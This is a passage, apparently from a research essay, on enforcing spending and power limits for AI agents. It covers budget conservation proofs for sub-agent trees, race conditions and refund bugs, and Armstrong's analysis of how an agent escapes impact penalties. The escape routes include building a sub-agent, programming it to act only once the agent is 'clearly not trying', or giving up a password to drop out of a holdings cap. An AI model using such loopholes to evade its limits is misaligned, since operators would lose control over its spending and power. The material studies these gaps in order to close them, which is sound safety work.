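| The software and the colleague | Four rows, one column | Yes | No |

The last column is the same throughout because moving a decision across the boundary rearranges the cells without adding or removing any. Whether a cap is enforced depends only on which worlds appear in the matrix, so an operator can't make a cap more secure by redescribing the agent. Jiang similarly found that the average reward of a fixed policy doesn't depend on where the agent ends. But the boundary affects who can comply with the cap, and therefore whom it makes sense to instruct.

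### What "the agent's use" refers to

In the world where the software asks and the colleague agrees, the agent used $40 if it is the software alone and $250 if it also includes the colleague. A cap of "at most $100 of use by the agent" therefore permits this world in the first frame and forbids it in the second. The cap's wording doesn't pick out any set of worlds until someone specifies the frame.

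The other two caps don't have this problem, because each specifies which spending it counts. "Charges to this account may not exceed $100" is met or broken in the same cases wherever anyone thinks the agent ends. So is "the software's charges, the colleague's salary for hours spent on the report and her purchases for it may not exceed $100 in total". The second cap is harder to check but equally definite, and the firm can state it without deciding whether the colleague is part of the agent.

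A precise cap can still be badly chosen. The account cap permits the outcome that costs the firm and its colleague the most, and the firm may not be able to enforce the total cap with the controls it has. The matrix shows both defects before the agent starts work, but it doesn't make a cap on the account limit everything the agent causes.

### What the theory leaves out

Cartesian frames contain no probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding them as future work. Without them, a colleague who agrees once in a thousand requests counts the same as one who always agrees, because the $250 cell is in the matrix either way. If she agrees with probability p, asking her costs on average

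$40 × (1 − p) + $250 × p = $40 + $210 × p,

which is under $100 as long as p is below about 0.29. A firm that runs thousands of reports and cares about its average bill might reasonably allow the agent to ask a colleague who agrees one time in five. A firm that can't afford a single $250 report should not, and for that firm the test of whether every cell lies within the cap is the right one.

There is also no rule for choosing a frame. Shah builds one in which the atmosphere is an agent that "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, while the environment determines whether the ice sheets melt. By trapping sunlight, the atmosphere can ensure that the world is not cool. The definitions allow this frame, but Shah's point is that nobody should model the atmosphere this way. The theory shows what follows from each boundary and how different boundaries are related, but the reasons for preferring one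 must come from elsewhere, such as the purpose of the cap.

Finally, the theory doesn't help anyone find frames in real systems. It assumes an agent that can freely choose among known options, and Shah cautions readers not to expect a method for locating agents inside a neural network. In the example, somebody wrote down two rows. An agent that makes ten independent yes-or-no decisions has 1,024 rows, and more if later decisions can depend on earlier results. Nobody will list them all for a real deployment, and one missing row is enough to make the analysis wrong. If nobody had noticed that the agent could start a free trial that later turns into a $120 subscription on its account, the matrix would still show the account cap as enforced.

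## What can be proved about a budget that agents pass on?

Checking a cap on resource use by listing everything an agent could do becomes impractical once it can start other agents, because each of them has options too. Developers can instead give every agent a budget and limit how it may divide that budget among the agents it starts. If all the agents follow these limits, the group stays within the original budget without anyone having to predict what they will do.

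### The conservation law

The rule is a conservation law: an agent's direct spending plus the budgets it hands to its sub-agents may not exceed its own budget. If agent A has budget b(A), spends d(A) directly and has sub-agents A1 to Ak, then

d(A) + b(A1) + … + b(Ak) ≤ b(A).

Let t(A) be the total spending of A and every agent below it. The law guarantees that t(A) ≤ b(A) for every agent in the tree. The proof is by induction, working upwards from the agents at the bottom:

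1. An agent without sub-agents spends only directly, so t(A) = d(A), and the law reduces to d(A) ≤ b(A).
2. Suppose the claim already holds for each of A's sub-agents. Then t(A) = d(A) + t(A1) + … + t(Ak) ≤ d(A) + b(A1) + … + b(Ak) ≤ b(A).

Repeating step 2 eventually reaches the agent at the top, whose budget is the cap.

Suppose the report-writing agent keeps $55 of its $100 and gives three sub-agents $15 each. It spends $50 directly, which is within its $55, and the sub-agents spend their $45, for a total of $95. Any sub-agent could divide its $15 among five helpers at $3 each without raising the group's maximum spending. But once the report-writing agent has spent $50, the law forbids giving a fourth sub-agent $15, because that $50 plus $60 for the four sub-agents is more than $100.

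The proof assumes that an agent stops once it has spent the part of its budget that it kept, and that no dollar is counted in two budgets. Both assumptions can fail in practice.

### Checking the plan before the agents start

Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, prove the law by the same induction for a system that writes software. Each agent's budget has six parts, and the law has to hold for each part separately. Before the system calls any model, a program goes through the planned agents once and rejects the plan if the budgets don't add up. In their worked example, an orchestrator (the agent that assigns the work) directs three others:

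| | Steps | Tool calls | Tokens | Seconds | Retries | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's budget | 30 | 100 | 500,000 | 300 | 5 | 3 |
| Researcher | 15 | 50 | 100,000 | 120 | 2 | 1 |
| Coder | 10 | 35 | 50,000 | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| Tester | 5 | 15 | 10,000 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of the three | 30 | 100 | 160,000 | 210 | 5 | 2 |

The diagram for this example checks only that the three budgets add up to no more than the orchestrator's, and the plan passes. The formal rule also counts the orchestrator's own spending. Under that rule the orchestrator can't take any steps or call any tools, because its whole budget for both has gone to the other three agents. Under the diagram's check alone, a parent with $100 could give three sub-agents $33 each, $99 in total, and then spend $50 itself.

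Checking the plan takes almost no computation and catches impossible plans early, but it can't measure future spending, so a separate tracker has to keep each agent's direct spending within its budget during the run. Retries draw on the same budget as first attempts, so they don't loosen the bound. The theorem also assumes that each tool call uses a fixed amount of the budget, but a model call's usage varies with the length of its reply. When usage is random, Talluri and colleagues offer only bounds weaker than a hard cap. They guarantee that expected spending stays within the budget, and they sketch a bound that would hold with high probability.

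The experiments provide little evidence about budgets on real coding tasks because they used a stand-in for the usual benchmark and mainly measured how well the system chose its team of agents.

### Contracts and the agent that used 56,000 tokens

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, build the conservation law into a contract for each agent. They open with a reported case in which two of four research agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. Their contract has seven parts:

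- the inputs the agent accepts
- the outputs it must deliver
- the skills and tools it may use
- its limits on each resource
- its time limit
- the criteria for success
- the conditions that end the contract

An orchestrator can issue contracts to other agents, as long as their budgets fit within its own. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% of the total for unexpected costs. When an agent finishes, its unspent budget returns to a shared pool for the others.

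They ran four experiments:

| Task | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents write and review code (70 problems) | 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, against no token limit and at most six rounds | 90% fewer tokens; 52.9% of problems solved instead of 60.0% |
| Three agents research a topic and report on it (50 topics) | Budgets and search limits, against none | No violations of the conservation law; quality varied less |
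| A model solves logic puzzles (50 puzzles) | Three contracts, with more or less time and reasoning | 70% solved under the tightest contract, 86% under the loosest |
| One agent writes crisis messages (24 scenarios) | A contract with a quality threshold and a limit on rounds, against no contract | 23% fewer tokens at similar quality |

In the coding experiment, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461 with contracts, and its variance was 525 times lower, which means the standard deviation fell from about 73,000 tokens to about 3,200. The 50,000-token cap probably contributed little, because agents with contracts normally used far less. They also had half as many rounds and saw regular updates on their remaining budget, and the experiment can't separate these effects. Ye and Tan report no statistically significant difference in success, but with 70 problems a real loss of quality remains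 possible.

The most informative result for a cap comes from a trial in the research experiment, in which an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the monitor stopped it. The result of no violations still holds, because it concerned the budgets handed out, which never added up to more than the total of 100,000. But step 1 of the proof assumes that an agent can't spend more than its budget, and this agent did.

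The monitor works between actions, because a call's token use is unknown until the call returns, so it can overshoot as Anthropic's session ceilings can. For example, an agent at 39,000 tokens passes the check, and if its next call uses 17,000, it reaches 56,000. Ye and Tan acknowledge this limitation and want providers to let customers interrupt a reply partway or reserve tokens with a guaranteed limit.

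As with those ceilings, the overshoot is at most one call per agent if each agent makes one call at a time. Under a $100 cap, four agents making calls of up to $2 each could spend $108 in total, so an operator who needs a true limit of $100 could set the cap at $92. The alternative is to set aside each call's maximum cost before making the call, as Khan's tool does.

In Agent Contracts, the orchestrator checks the budgets when it hands them out, before the other agents have used any resources. Talluri and colleagues say that Agent Contracts enforces conservation only at run time, after agents have consumed resources, which is a fair description of how it handles consumption but not budgets. Resource use still has to be monitored after the budgets are checked.

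### Three agents and one counter

Agents can also break a cap by spending the same money at the same time. Khan reproduced this failure with three sub-agents that shared a budget of 60 units, worth $0.0006. Each call cost 23 units, so the budget covered two calls but not three. All three sub-agents checked the shared counter before any of them had recorded a cost, so all three called the model and together spent 69 units. This happened in all 30 trials, but the trials were close to identical and amount to little more than one observation.

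Khan then tried safer designs. With a lock, a sub-agent checks the counter and reserves the estimated cost of its call, 31 units, before another can read the counter. With separate budgets, the parent divides the money among the sub-agents at the start.

| Design | Total budget | Calls made | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 |
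| Separate budgets | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate budgets | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Separate budgets kept the total within the cap but could be wasteful. With 60 units in total, each sub-agent had 20, less than the estimate for one call, so none of them could make a call.

Khan's tool uses the programming language Rust to enforce the division. It treats a budget as an affine value, one that a program can use at most once. When a parent divides its budget, the program can no longer use the original, and the compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or spends it after giving it away. The same dollar can't be in two budgets, so this assumption of the proof holds automatically. A shared counter with a correct lock is just as safe, and for a single agent Khan found that four lines of ordinary code did equally well. The benefit of Rust is that the compiler catches these mistakes when a developer is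 careless.

Khan attributes 11 entries in the catalogue of budget overruns to this kind of failure. A second person classified the entries independently, and the two agreed closely on what kind of report each entry was (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They agreed only moderately on the cause (0.44), so the count of 11 is approximate. To test whether the overruns were an artefact of how the catalogue's projects were chosen, Khan also searched 20 popular projects picked without regard to budget problems and found candidate cases in 12 of them. One person did that search, and much of the evidence is thin.

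Khan's solution currently has limited reach. None of the projects in the catalogue uses Rust, and the compiler's guarantee covers only a single running program, so it can't stop two programs on different machines from each treating the last dollar as its own.

### How a refund turns two payments into three

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, study agents that run on separate machines, where messages get lost and programs crash. In their main example, an operator permits two payments and gives one each to workers A and B, so the budgets obey the conservation law. A controller, the program that oversees the workers, keeps the ledger:

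| Event | Ledger | Payments that have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Worker B makes its payment | 1 made, 1 left | 1 |
| Worker A sends its payment request, and the reply gets lost | 1 made, 1 reserved | 1, with A's still on its way |
| The controller stops waiting, assumes A has failed and refunds its payment | 1 made, 1 left | 1 |
| Worker B spends the refund | 2 made, 0 left | 2 |
| A's original payment goes through | 2 made, 0 left | 3 |

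The ledger adds up to two in every row, and each decision looks reasonable given the information the controller has, but the refund is the mistake. Returning unspent money to a pool, as Agent Contracts does, is safe when an agent has finished, whereas the controller has evidence only that A has stopped answering.

However long the controller waits for a reply, it can't tell whether the request never ran or whether it ran and its reply is late.

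### Conserving the ledger and conserving the effects

Zhu and Wang therefore prove two separate properties. Ledger conservation means that no unit of the budget appears or disappears in the records:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

Money in transit is on its way from one agent to another, and neither can spend it. Reserved money is held for a request that has not been sent yet. Quarantined money is held for a request that may have been sent and whose outcome is unknown. Committed money has paid for a confirmed effect, and forfeited money is what the operator has given up on for good.

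The proof treats each cent or permitted call as a separate object. Every step of the protocol takes each unit it moves from exactly one of the six places and puts it in exactly one place, and a repeated message changes nothing. By induction over the steps, every unit is in exactly one place at all times, including during a crash.

Effect conservation compares the ledger with the effects that the gateway observes. Each observed effect must have exactly one ledger entry, and the actual cost of confirmed effects plus the maximum cost of unresolved ones must not exceed the amount issued. In the example with two workers, the ledger balances in the last row, but effect conservation fails because A's late payment no longer has an entry.

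To keep both properties, the protocol sets money aside before anything happens and releases it only on proof. Suppose the report-writing agent wants to pay a vendor a fee that could be as high as $12:

1. The database that holds the agent's budget moves $12 from available to reserved and saves the change to disk.
2. In one further write, it moves the $12 to quarantine and signs a permit for this particular payment.
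3. The gateway checks the permit and accepts the payment once, even if the request arrives several times.
4. If a receipt shows that the vendor charged $10, the database commits $10 and makes the other $2 available again.
5. If the gateway instead proves that the payment never happened and never can, all $12 becomes available.
6. If neither proof arrives, the $12 stays in quarantine, or the operator forfeits it.

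Reserved and quarantined money need separate entries because of crashes. If the $12 is still reserved when the database restarts, the request can't have left, so releasing the money is safe. If the $12 is in quarantine, the vendor may already have received the request.

An operator who loses contact with a worker can tell the gateway to reject the worker's new requests, which Zhu and Wang call a fence. The fence doesn't cancel payments that the gateway accepted earlier, so that money stays charged until their outcome is known. The protocol is safe, but it sometimes freezes money that nobody spent. If the vendor's reply never comes, the agent may have to finish its report with $88.

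Zhu and Wang argue that the bound needs four conditions together, and they give a counterexample for each using a budget of one unit:

| Missing condition | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Each unit has one owner | Two agents use the same unit for two valid payments |
| Each approval leads to at most one effect | One approval produces two payments |
| Receipts show the full charge | A payment costs one unit, but the receipt shows zero |
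| The gateway rejects old requests before anyone reuses their money | An old request goes through after its unit has passed to another agent |

Off-the-shelf parts may therefore not be enough. A gateway that recognises repeated requests prevents a second payment for the same order, but it doesn't stop two different orders from spending the same dollar.

### When the work of several agents comes together

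In a tree, each agent gets its budget from one parent, but real tasks often have joins, where one agent combines the work of several others. Suppose two sub-agents research different halves of a report and a reviewer merges their drafts. If each sub-agent passes its remaining budget to the reviewer, adding the two amounts seems natural.

That is correct only if the amounts are separate sums of money. Suppose both sub-agents hold a reference to the same $15 that the main agent set aside for reviewing. A reviewer that adds up the two references gets $30, although only $15 exists. This can't happen in a tree, where money reaches each agent by a single path. The theorem by Talluri and colleagues covers only such trees, although the tasks in their system can form more general graphs.

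Zhu and Wang allow a join only if the two budgets share no units and a single step empties both as it creates the new one. They also separate the graph of tasks from the graph of money, so the reviewer can read both drafts without receiving either sub-agent's budget. The reviewer often needs no join, because the main agent can give it a budget directly.

### Agents that lose contact with each other

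Suppose two agents know that $1 of a shared budget is left, and then the connection between them fails. We might want each agent to be able to spend the dollar without asking anyone, and also want the dollar to be spent only once. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can guarantee both:

1. If only the first agent wants to spend the dollar, it must be able to approve the purchase using what it knows locally.
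2. If only the second agent wants to spend it, the same is true of the second agent.
3. If both want to spend it while they are out of contact, each is in the same position as if it were the only one asking, so both approve and they spend $2.

Choosing at random doesn't help, because in some runs both agents would still choose to spend. The proof assumes only that the connection between the agents is broken and that the money isn't assigned to either of them, so it holds even if no agent crashes or is malicious.

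Operators can avoid this problem by giving the dollar to one agent in advance. That agent can then spend it while cut off, and the other must refuse or wait. Agents that have to keep working alone therefore need separate budgets, which bring back the waste in Khan's experiment. If the agents have $5 each, neither can buy an $8 dataset while the connection is down, even though $10 remains between them. Operators can reduce the waste by dividing money according to expected need and rebalancing before a known interruption, but they can't eliminate it.

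### What a computer has checked

The general results rest on proofs written by hand. Zhu and Wang also used model checking, in which a program checks every state that a small version of the system can reach. Their model of payments and refunds had two units of budget and two agents, and the checker found no violation in 16,592 states. A second program that they wrote separately reached the same number of states and also found no violation. The model of divided and joined budgets had four units and only 21 states.

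The checks could detect errors. When Zhu and Wang changed the rules to allow refunds after a timeout, the checker found a sequence that broke the budget. When they let a join accept outdated and overlapping budgets, it found a case with eight claims on four units.

They also ran the payment protocol as two real programs with databases and killed a program at nine points during ten test cases. A separate program examined the records and found no violation.

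These results cover less than the theorems do. The payment model assigns each unit a single location by definition, so it could never have shown a unit in two places, the central error that the hand-written proof rules out. The real programs didn't transfer budgets between databases or join them. Scripted events replaced the agents' decisions, so no language model took part, and there was no outside payment company. Anyone who builds such a system would still have to show that every part of their code behaves like the mathematical model.

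### What has to pass through the gateway

Zhu and Wang state nine assumptions. Three of them are enough for the ledger to balance: nobody can forge a budget, each database saves a change completely or not at all, and each budget is issued once and decisions about it are final. Another requires the software that connects the agents to pass on identifiers and amounts unchanged. The other five link the ledger to real effects:

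- The gateway correctly identifies what each request will do and which resource it will use.
- It treats repeated requests as one and rejects those from agents it has cut off.
- It can hold each request to a maximum charge.
- Its reports of outcomes are complete and never contradict each other.
- Every effect that counts towards the budget passes through it.

Requiring a known maximum charge excludes some services. If a provider reveals the price only afterwards and can charge more than the amount set aside, as can happen with models that bill for hidden reasoning, no calculation by the customer can guarantee a spending limit.

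Zhu and Wang call the last assumption complete mediation, and the result about real effects depends on it. An agent with its own password for a cloud service can start a machine without asking the gateway. It can also buy something through a website, or call an approved tool that calls an unapproved one. In each case the ledger would still balance, because it would have no entry for the spending. Mediation therefore has to be enforced outside the ledger, for example by keeping passwords away from the agent and blocking its other network connections.

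The theorem also applies to one grant, an amount somebody has authorised, at a time. If the research department and the marketing department each authorise $100 for the same report, both ledgers can balance while the firm spends $200. Zhu and Wang note that to limit the total, the issuer must take both grants out of a single larger one.

Suppose the firm in the invented example sends model calls, tool fees and cloud jobs through one gateway and charges them all to the $100 grant. The agent's spending can then no longer reach the deployment's total of $120. The gateway must refuse either the $25 cloud job or some of the other spending, whether the main agent or a sub-agent makes the request, and even if the job would run after the task has ended. The vendor's own computing costs count only through its fee, and the colleague's dataset doesn't pass through the gateway.

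The theorem limits the total of all mediated effects charged to one grant, whichever agent caused them. Proving it doesn't require deciding where one agent ends and another begins. The firm must still decide which effects have to pass through the gateway and which grant each one is charged to.

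## Why does a limit on one agent's power fail when it builds another?

The gateway theorem limits a grant of money, whichever agents spend it. Many limits instead refer to one agent, such as "the agent may hold no more than $100" or "the agent may not gain power". These limits are indexical, meaning they depend on what one named agent does or could do rather than on what happens in the world. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that an agent can escape an indexical limit on its power by building a second agent. His argument concerns the rewards that steer an agent's behaviour, but some resource caps can be escaped in the same way.

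### Penalties for side effects

Designers who train an agent with rewards usually reward the task and can't list everything the agent should leave alone. In an example from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, an agent that earns its reward for crossing a room quickly will break a vase standing on the shortest path. An impact penalty is a deduction that grows with the difference the agent makes to the world. At each step the agent receives

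r − β × d(s, s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world and s′ is a baseline state. The function d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. This is more flexible than a ban. An agent that may never do anything irreversible can't make an omelette. With a suitable β, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through the vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

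The baseline determines which changes count against the agent. If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, the agent is also penalized for changes that others cause. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that has to keep the world as it was does best by taking the sushi off the belt before the customer can eat it.

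The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore does best to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

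The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the actual world with the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. The agent is then penalized once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by undoing the rescue.

Researchers have also proposed several ways to measure the distance from the baseline:

| Measure | What it compares with the baseline | What it penalises |
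|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | The expected values of a very large number of variables that describe the world | Any difference |
| Relative reachability | How easily the agent could reach each possible state of the world | Losses only |
| Attainable utility | How well the agent could do at each of a set of other goals | Gains and losses |

The first measure comes from Armstrong's earlier work in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), and Krakovna and colleagues introduced the second. The third comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. The designer picks n auxiliary goals, and Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and pursued that goal from then on. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, the penalty for action a is

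|Q_1(s, a) − Q_1(s, ∅)| + … + |Q_n(s, a) − Q_n(s, ∅)|.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything the designer cares about. In experiments by Turner and colleagues, five randomly generated goals were enough to discourage side effects. The penalty covers gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue these goals. An agent that hides from people who want to switch it off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would allow this.

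Relative reachability and attainable utility are indexical because both depend on what the agent could do. Twenty billion questions is not indexical, because its variables, such as the price of copper, have the same value whoever caused them to change.

### Two buttons and a spare robot

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) puts a robot, A, in a small grid. A earns a reward of 1 when any robot first steps on a blue button. A reward that arrives after n turns is multiplied by γ^n, where γ is below 1, so A's reward is larger the sooner the blue button is pressed. The penalty uses a single auxiliary goal, which pays 1 when any robot first steps on a red button. A starts eight turns away from the red button, so its ability to achieve the auxiliary goal starts at γ^8.

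Suppose that the penalty covers only gains in this ability and uses the inaction baseline. If A did nothing, nothing in the grid would change, so the baseline stays at γ^8. When A is d turns from the red button, its penalty is its weight multiplied by

max(0, γ^d − γ^8).

The penalty is zero as long as A stays at least eight turns away from the red button. A short corridor leads to the blue button, but it passes right beside the red one. If γ is 0.95, A's ability one turn from the red button would be 0.95 against a baseline of 0.66, so the penalty for that turn alone would be 0.29 times the weight. With a large enough weight, A takes a winding 28-turn corridor that avoids the red button, so the blue button is worth 0.95^28, or about 0.24.

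So far the penalty works, since A takes a long detour to avoid gaining power. But A can assemble three parts beside it into a second robot. This sub-agent can walk down the short corridor and reach the blue button in 9 turns. If A takes 5 turns to build it, the reward arrives after 14 turns and is worth about 0.49, twice as much as before. Building the sub-agent gives A a higher return whenever it takes fewer than 19 turns.

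A incurs no penalty while the sub-agent walks past the red button, because the penalty depends only on how soon A itself could press the button. A is still eight turns away, and the definition ignores that the sub-agent could press it in one.

A can also avoid a penalty for building the sub-agent. A assembles the robot without legs, gives it a program that nobody can easily change, and attaches the legs last. The program tells the sub-agent to do nothing until A is clearly not trying to get the red button pressed, and after that to do anything except press it. If A did try, the sub-agent would do nothing and A would still need eight turns to get the button pressed, so A's measured ability never changes. In practice A never tries, so the sub-agent starts acting.

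Under the stepwise baseline, the sub-agent doesn't even need to avoid the red button. A can program it to wait two turns and then do anything. After starting the sub-agent, A does nothing. Each step compares A's action with doing nothing, so the penalty is zero whatever the sub-agent does.

Krakovna and colleagues had already modified the stepwise baseline to catch delayed effects, such as a vase breaking several steps after an agent puts it on a conveyor belt. Their version compares two forecasts, one following the agent's latest action and one following inaction, and assumes in both that the agent does nothing afterwards. Armstrong finds that this helps only partly, because once the sub-agent exists, the modified baseline behaves like the ordinary inaction baseline, which leaves the first loophole open.

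Armstrong's earlier essay, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, describes a grid where the gain in power is easier to see. Any robot that touches one of several glowing squares can teleport from then on, and the penalty makes A stay two moves away from them as it zigzags down a long corridor. A sub-agent can go straight to a glowing square and teleport to the goal. A has gained no power by the penalty's measure, but the grid now contains a robot with the power the designer wanted to prevent.

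Armstrong worked these examples out by hand, so they show that the definition allows the loophole, but not that a trained agent would find it. The experiments by Turner and colleagues couldn't have shown this either, because their agents could only move in four directions or stand still, and had nothing to build.

### What the penalty still limits

The sub-agent in the first grid is still partly constrained. If the red button lay in the middle of the short corridor, the sub-agent would have to step on it. A's expected reward on the auxiliary goal would then rise as the sub-agent approached the button, even if A stood still, and A would be penalized. Unlike A, the sub-agent is limited only in what it does, not in what it could do.

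Armstrong shows that this is true beyond the grid. Let P(A) be the best result that A could achieve on an auxiliary goal, given how the sub-agent would respond, minus the baseline. Let P(pair) be the best result the two could achieve if both pursued that goal, minus the same baseline. The pair can always do at least as well as A can with a sub-agent that follows its program, so

P(pair) ≥ P(A).

What follows depends on whether the penalty covers losses or gains:

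- A penalty on losses is max(0, −P), which falls as P rises. The pair's penalty is then never larger than A's, so A can't keep its own penalty low without keeping the pair's low too.
- A penalty on gains is max(0, P), which rises with P. A low penalty for A then places no limit on what the pair could do. It limits only the result that the pair actually achieves, which can't exceed the best that A could have achieved.

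Another version of the grid illustrates the result for losses. The sub-agent needs legs, and A has only its own to give. A starts 15 turns from the red button. If A gives its legs away, its ability to get the button pressed drops from γ^15 to zero, unless the sub-agent would press it on A's order. A can therefore give up its legs without a penalty only if the sub-agent obeys it.

Under a penalty on gains, obedience has the opposite effect. If a sub-agent beside the red button would go there when A shouted "go south", A could get the button pressed in one turn, and A's measured ability would jump to γ. To use the short corridor without a penalty, A has to give up that control. Attainable utility penalises both gains and losses, so A does best with a sub-agent it controls just enough to keep its own measured ability unchanged. Armstrong compares this to someone who keeps little cash but carries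 a bank card.

The results for the different penalties and baselines are:

| Type of penalty | Example | Does a sub-agent defeat it under the stepwise baseline? | Under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not indexical | Twenty billion questions | Yes | No |
| Indexical, on losses of ability | Relative reachability | Yes | No |
| Indexical, on gains in ability | Attainable utility, which also covers losses | Yes | Mostly |

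The table has a column for each baseline partly because Victoria Krakovna pointed out that the baseline matters as well as the measure, as Armstrong acknowledges in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. She suspected that twenty billion questions would fail under the stepwise baseline, and the table shows that it does. She also expected attainable utility to work under the inaction baseline, but by Armstrong's analysis it mostly doesn't.

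### A sub-agent and a boulder

The natural fix is to also penalise A for what its sub-agents could do. Armstrong objects that the designer would first have to define a sub-agent. The thing A sends down the corridor could be a simple robot or a boulder that A has pushed. Neither can turn towards the red button as it passes, because the boulder's momentum and the robot's program keep them going straight. To say that the robot "could have" pressed the button, the designer would have to imagine it with a different program, and nothing in the definition explains why we should imagine such a change for the robot but not for the boulder.

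Extending a limit to cover an agent "and its sub-agents" therefore requires a rule for where an agent ends, which the original limit lacked. Armstrong also notes that A could get a similar result without building anything, by restricting its own future options, as Garrabrant's agents do when they commit. For example, if A made itself unable to turn while walking, it could go down the short corridor without ever being able to reach the red button.

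A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* thought the designer could avoid the problem by choosing better auxiliary goals, such as one that rewards reaching any state except the one before the sub-agent existed. In a forecast where A does nothing, the state changes only if there is a sub-agent, so building one incurs a penalty. Armstrong replied that this still requires identifying sub-agents in general, which he suspects is impossible. The commenter answered that it requires identifying only the starting state.

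The commenter seems right about that, but the goal penalizes the sub-agent because it penalizes every lasting change, including harmless ones. Armstrong's second objection, which the commenter accepted, was that the sub-agent's penalty has to be larger than the penalty for other ways to do the task, and a sub-agent with fine control over its surroundings might keep its penalty very small.

Another proposed repair drops the auxiliary goals and penalises A for becoming better able to achieve its own main goal. This prevents A from growing more capable in ways that the auxiliary goals miss. This version also has a loophole, because it compares each action with a single turn of doing nothing. A programs the sub-agent to waste one turn if A finishes it on schedule, and to start immediately if A finishes it a turn late. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn then lead to the same result, so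 no step of the construction incurs a penalty. Once the sub-agent is running, A does nothing and incurs no penalty.

One commenter on Armstrong's illustrated essay doubted that a definition this simple could work, because the penalty treats sub-agents and humans alike. If the designer removed the comparison with doing nothing in order to catch sub-agents, A would have a reason to stop people from getting better at the auxiliary goals. The commenter compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, which depends on his age and much else, and expected a reliable measure to need similar detail about the agent's surroundings. Another commenter argued that responsibility is a distraction and that simple measures already work in complex environments.

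Researchers still build on attainable utility. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses an extension of it as one of five parts of a design for agents that accept correction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with other scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent runs, to limit how often bad outcomes occur in the long run. It also restates the original penalty, which is still zero whenever the agent takes the baseline action.

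### The same gap in a resource cap

Suppose the firm in the example limits its report-writing agent to holding $100 at any time, in money or credit. A cloud company offers $200 of free credit with every new account. The agent spends $5 on a small program that opens an account and uses all the credit to run analyses for the report. The agent never holds more than $100, yet its program uses $200. Budgets that pass through a gateway don't solve this, because the credit never came out of the firm's grant.

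The firm might respond by counting every account the agent can draw on. This count includes the program's $200 as long as the agent keeps the account's password. If the agent hands over the password and deletes its own copy, the $200 drops out of the count and the program keeps running. As in the grid, the agent escapes the limit by giving up control. The accounting test of control in IFRS 10 would have the same weakness if someone applied it to the agent's programs, because it also depends on who has power over what.

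A cap on what an agent holds can fail even if the agent builds no sub-agent. An agent that spends its $100 and receives another $100 the next day never exceeds the cap, however often this happens. Armstrong's example of a person with little cash and a bank card is similar.

A cap on the total resources used for a task, whoever supplies them, closes these gaps. If the firm allows no more than $100 worth of resources to go into the report, the $200 of credit counts against the cap whether a sub-agent, a script or something else used it.

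The drawback is that the agent is also held responsible for things it didn't cause. If a manager had ordered a $300 survey for the report before the agent started, the cap would already be broken. The agent could help bring spending back under the cap only by getting the survey cancelled, like the robot that takes the customer's sushi off the belt.

An inaction baseline would remove the survey from the count, because the manager would have paid for it anyway. The firm would then cap the difference between what the report used and what it would have used without the agent. The firm can only estimate the second amount. According to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, when chance affects events, a comparison with a baseline partly measures chance. If the firm's weekly cloud bill normally varies between $450 and $550, comparing bills won't reveal the agent's $25 job. A net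 measure would also credit the agent for savings, so an agent that cancelled a $50 subscription the report no longer needed could spend another $50.

The stepwise baseline would be worse for a cap because it counts only what the agent is adding at each moment. Once the agent has scheduled its cloud job, the job runs whether or not the agent does anything more, so a check would record nothing while the job spent its $25.

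### Actual use and possible use

The comparison between penalties and caps is loose in one important respect, because attainable utility measures what an agent could do, while most caps count what it has used. To close Armstrong's gap, a designer has to define what the sub-agent could have done under a different program, which is hard, as the boulder example shows. To close the gap in a spending cap, the firm has to find out what the program actually used, which an invoice or a meter can show. The firm doesn't need to tell sub-agents from boulders, because it can count the fuel used to deliver a boulder even though the boulder has no options to assess. It still needs a rule for which bills to trace back to the agent.

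A cap on an agent's holdings or permissions is closer to an impact penalty, because a balance or a password matters for what the agent could do with it. Armstrong's argument therefore applies to such caps almost unchanged.

Counting only actual use also has a drawback, because it leaves out what the agent has made possible. On the day the agent opens the free account, only the $5 for setting it up counts toward a cap on use, even if the program could use the whole $200 by the next morning.

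## When does spending by other people or firms count as the agent's?

A gateway can count every charge that passes through it, but people and firms also use resources because of something an agent said or sent. In the invented example, the scaffold's ledger shows $95 of the $400. The rest is the $25 cloud job, the $70 of the vendor's compute that the fee didn't cover, and the $210 for the colleague's time and dataset. The firm needs an attribution test, a criterion for when to charge the agent for resources that somebody else used.

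### Five attribution tests

At least five tests are plausible:

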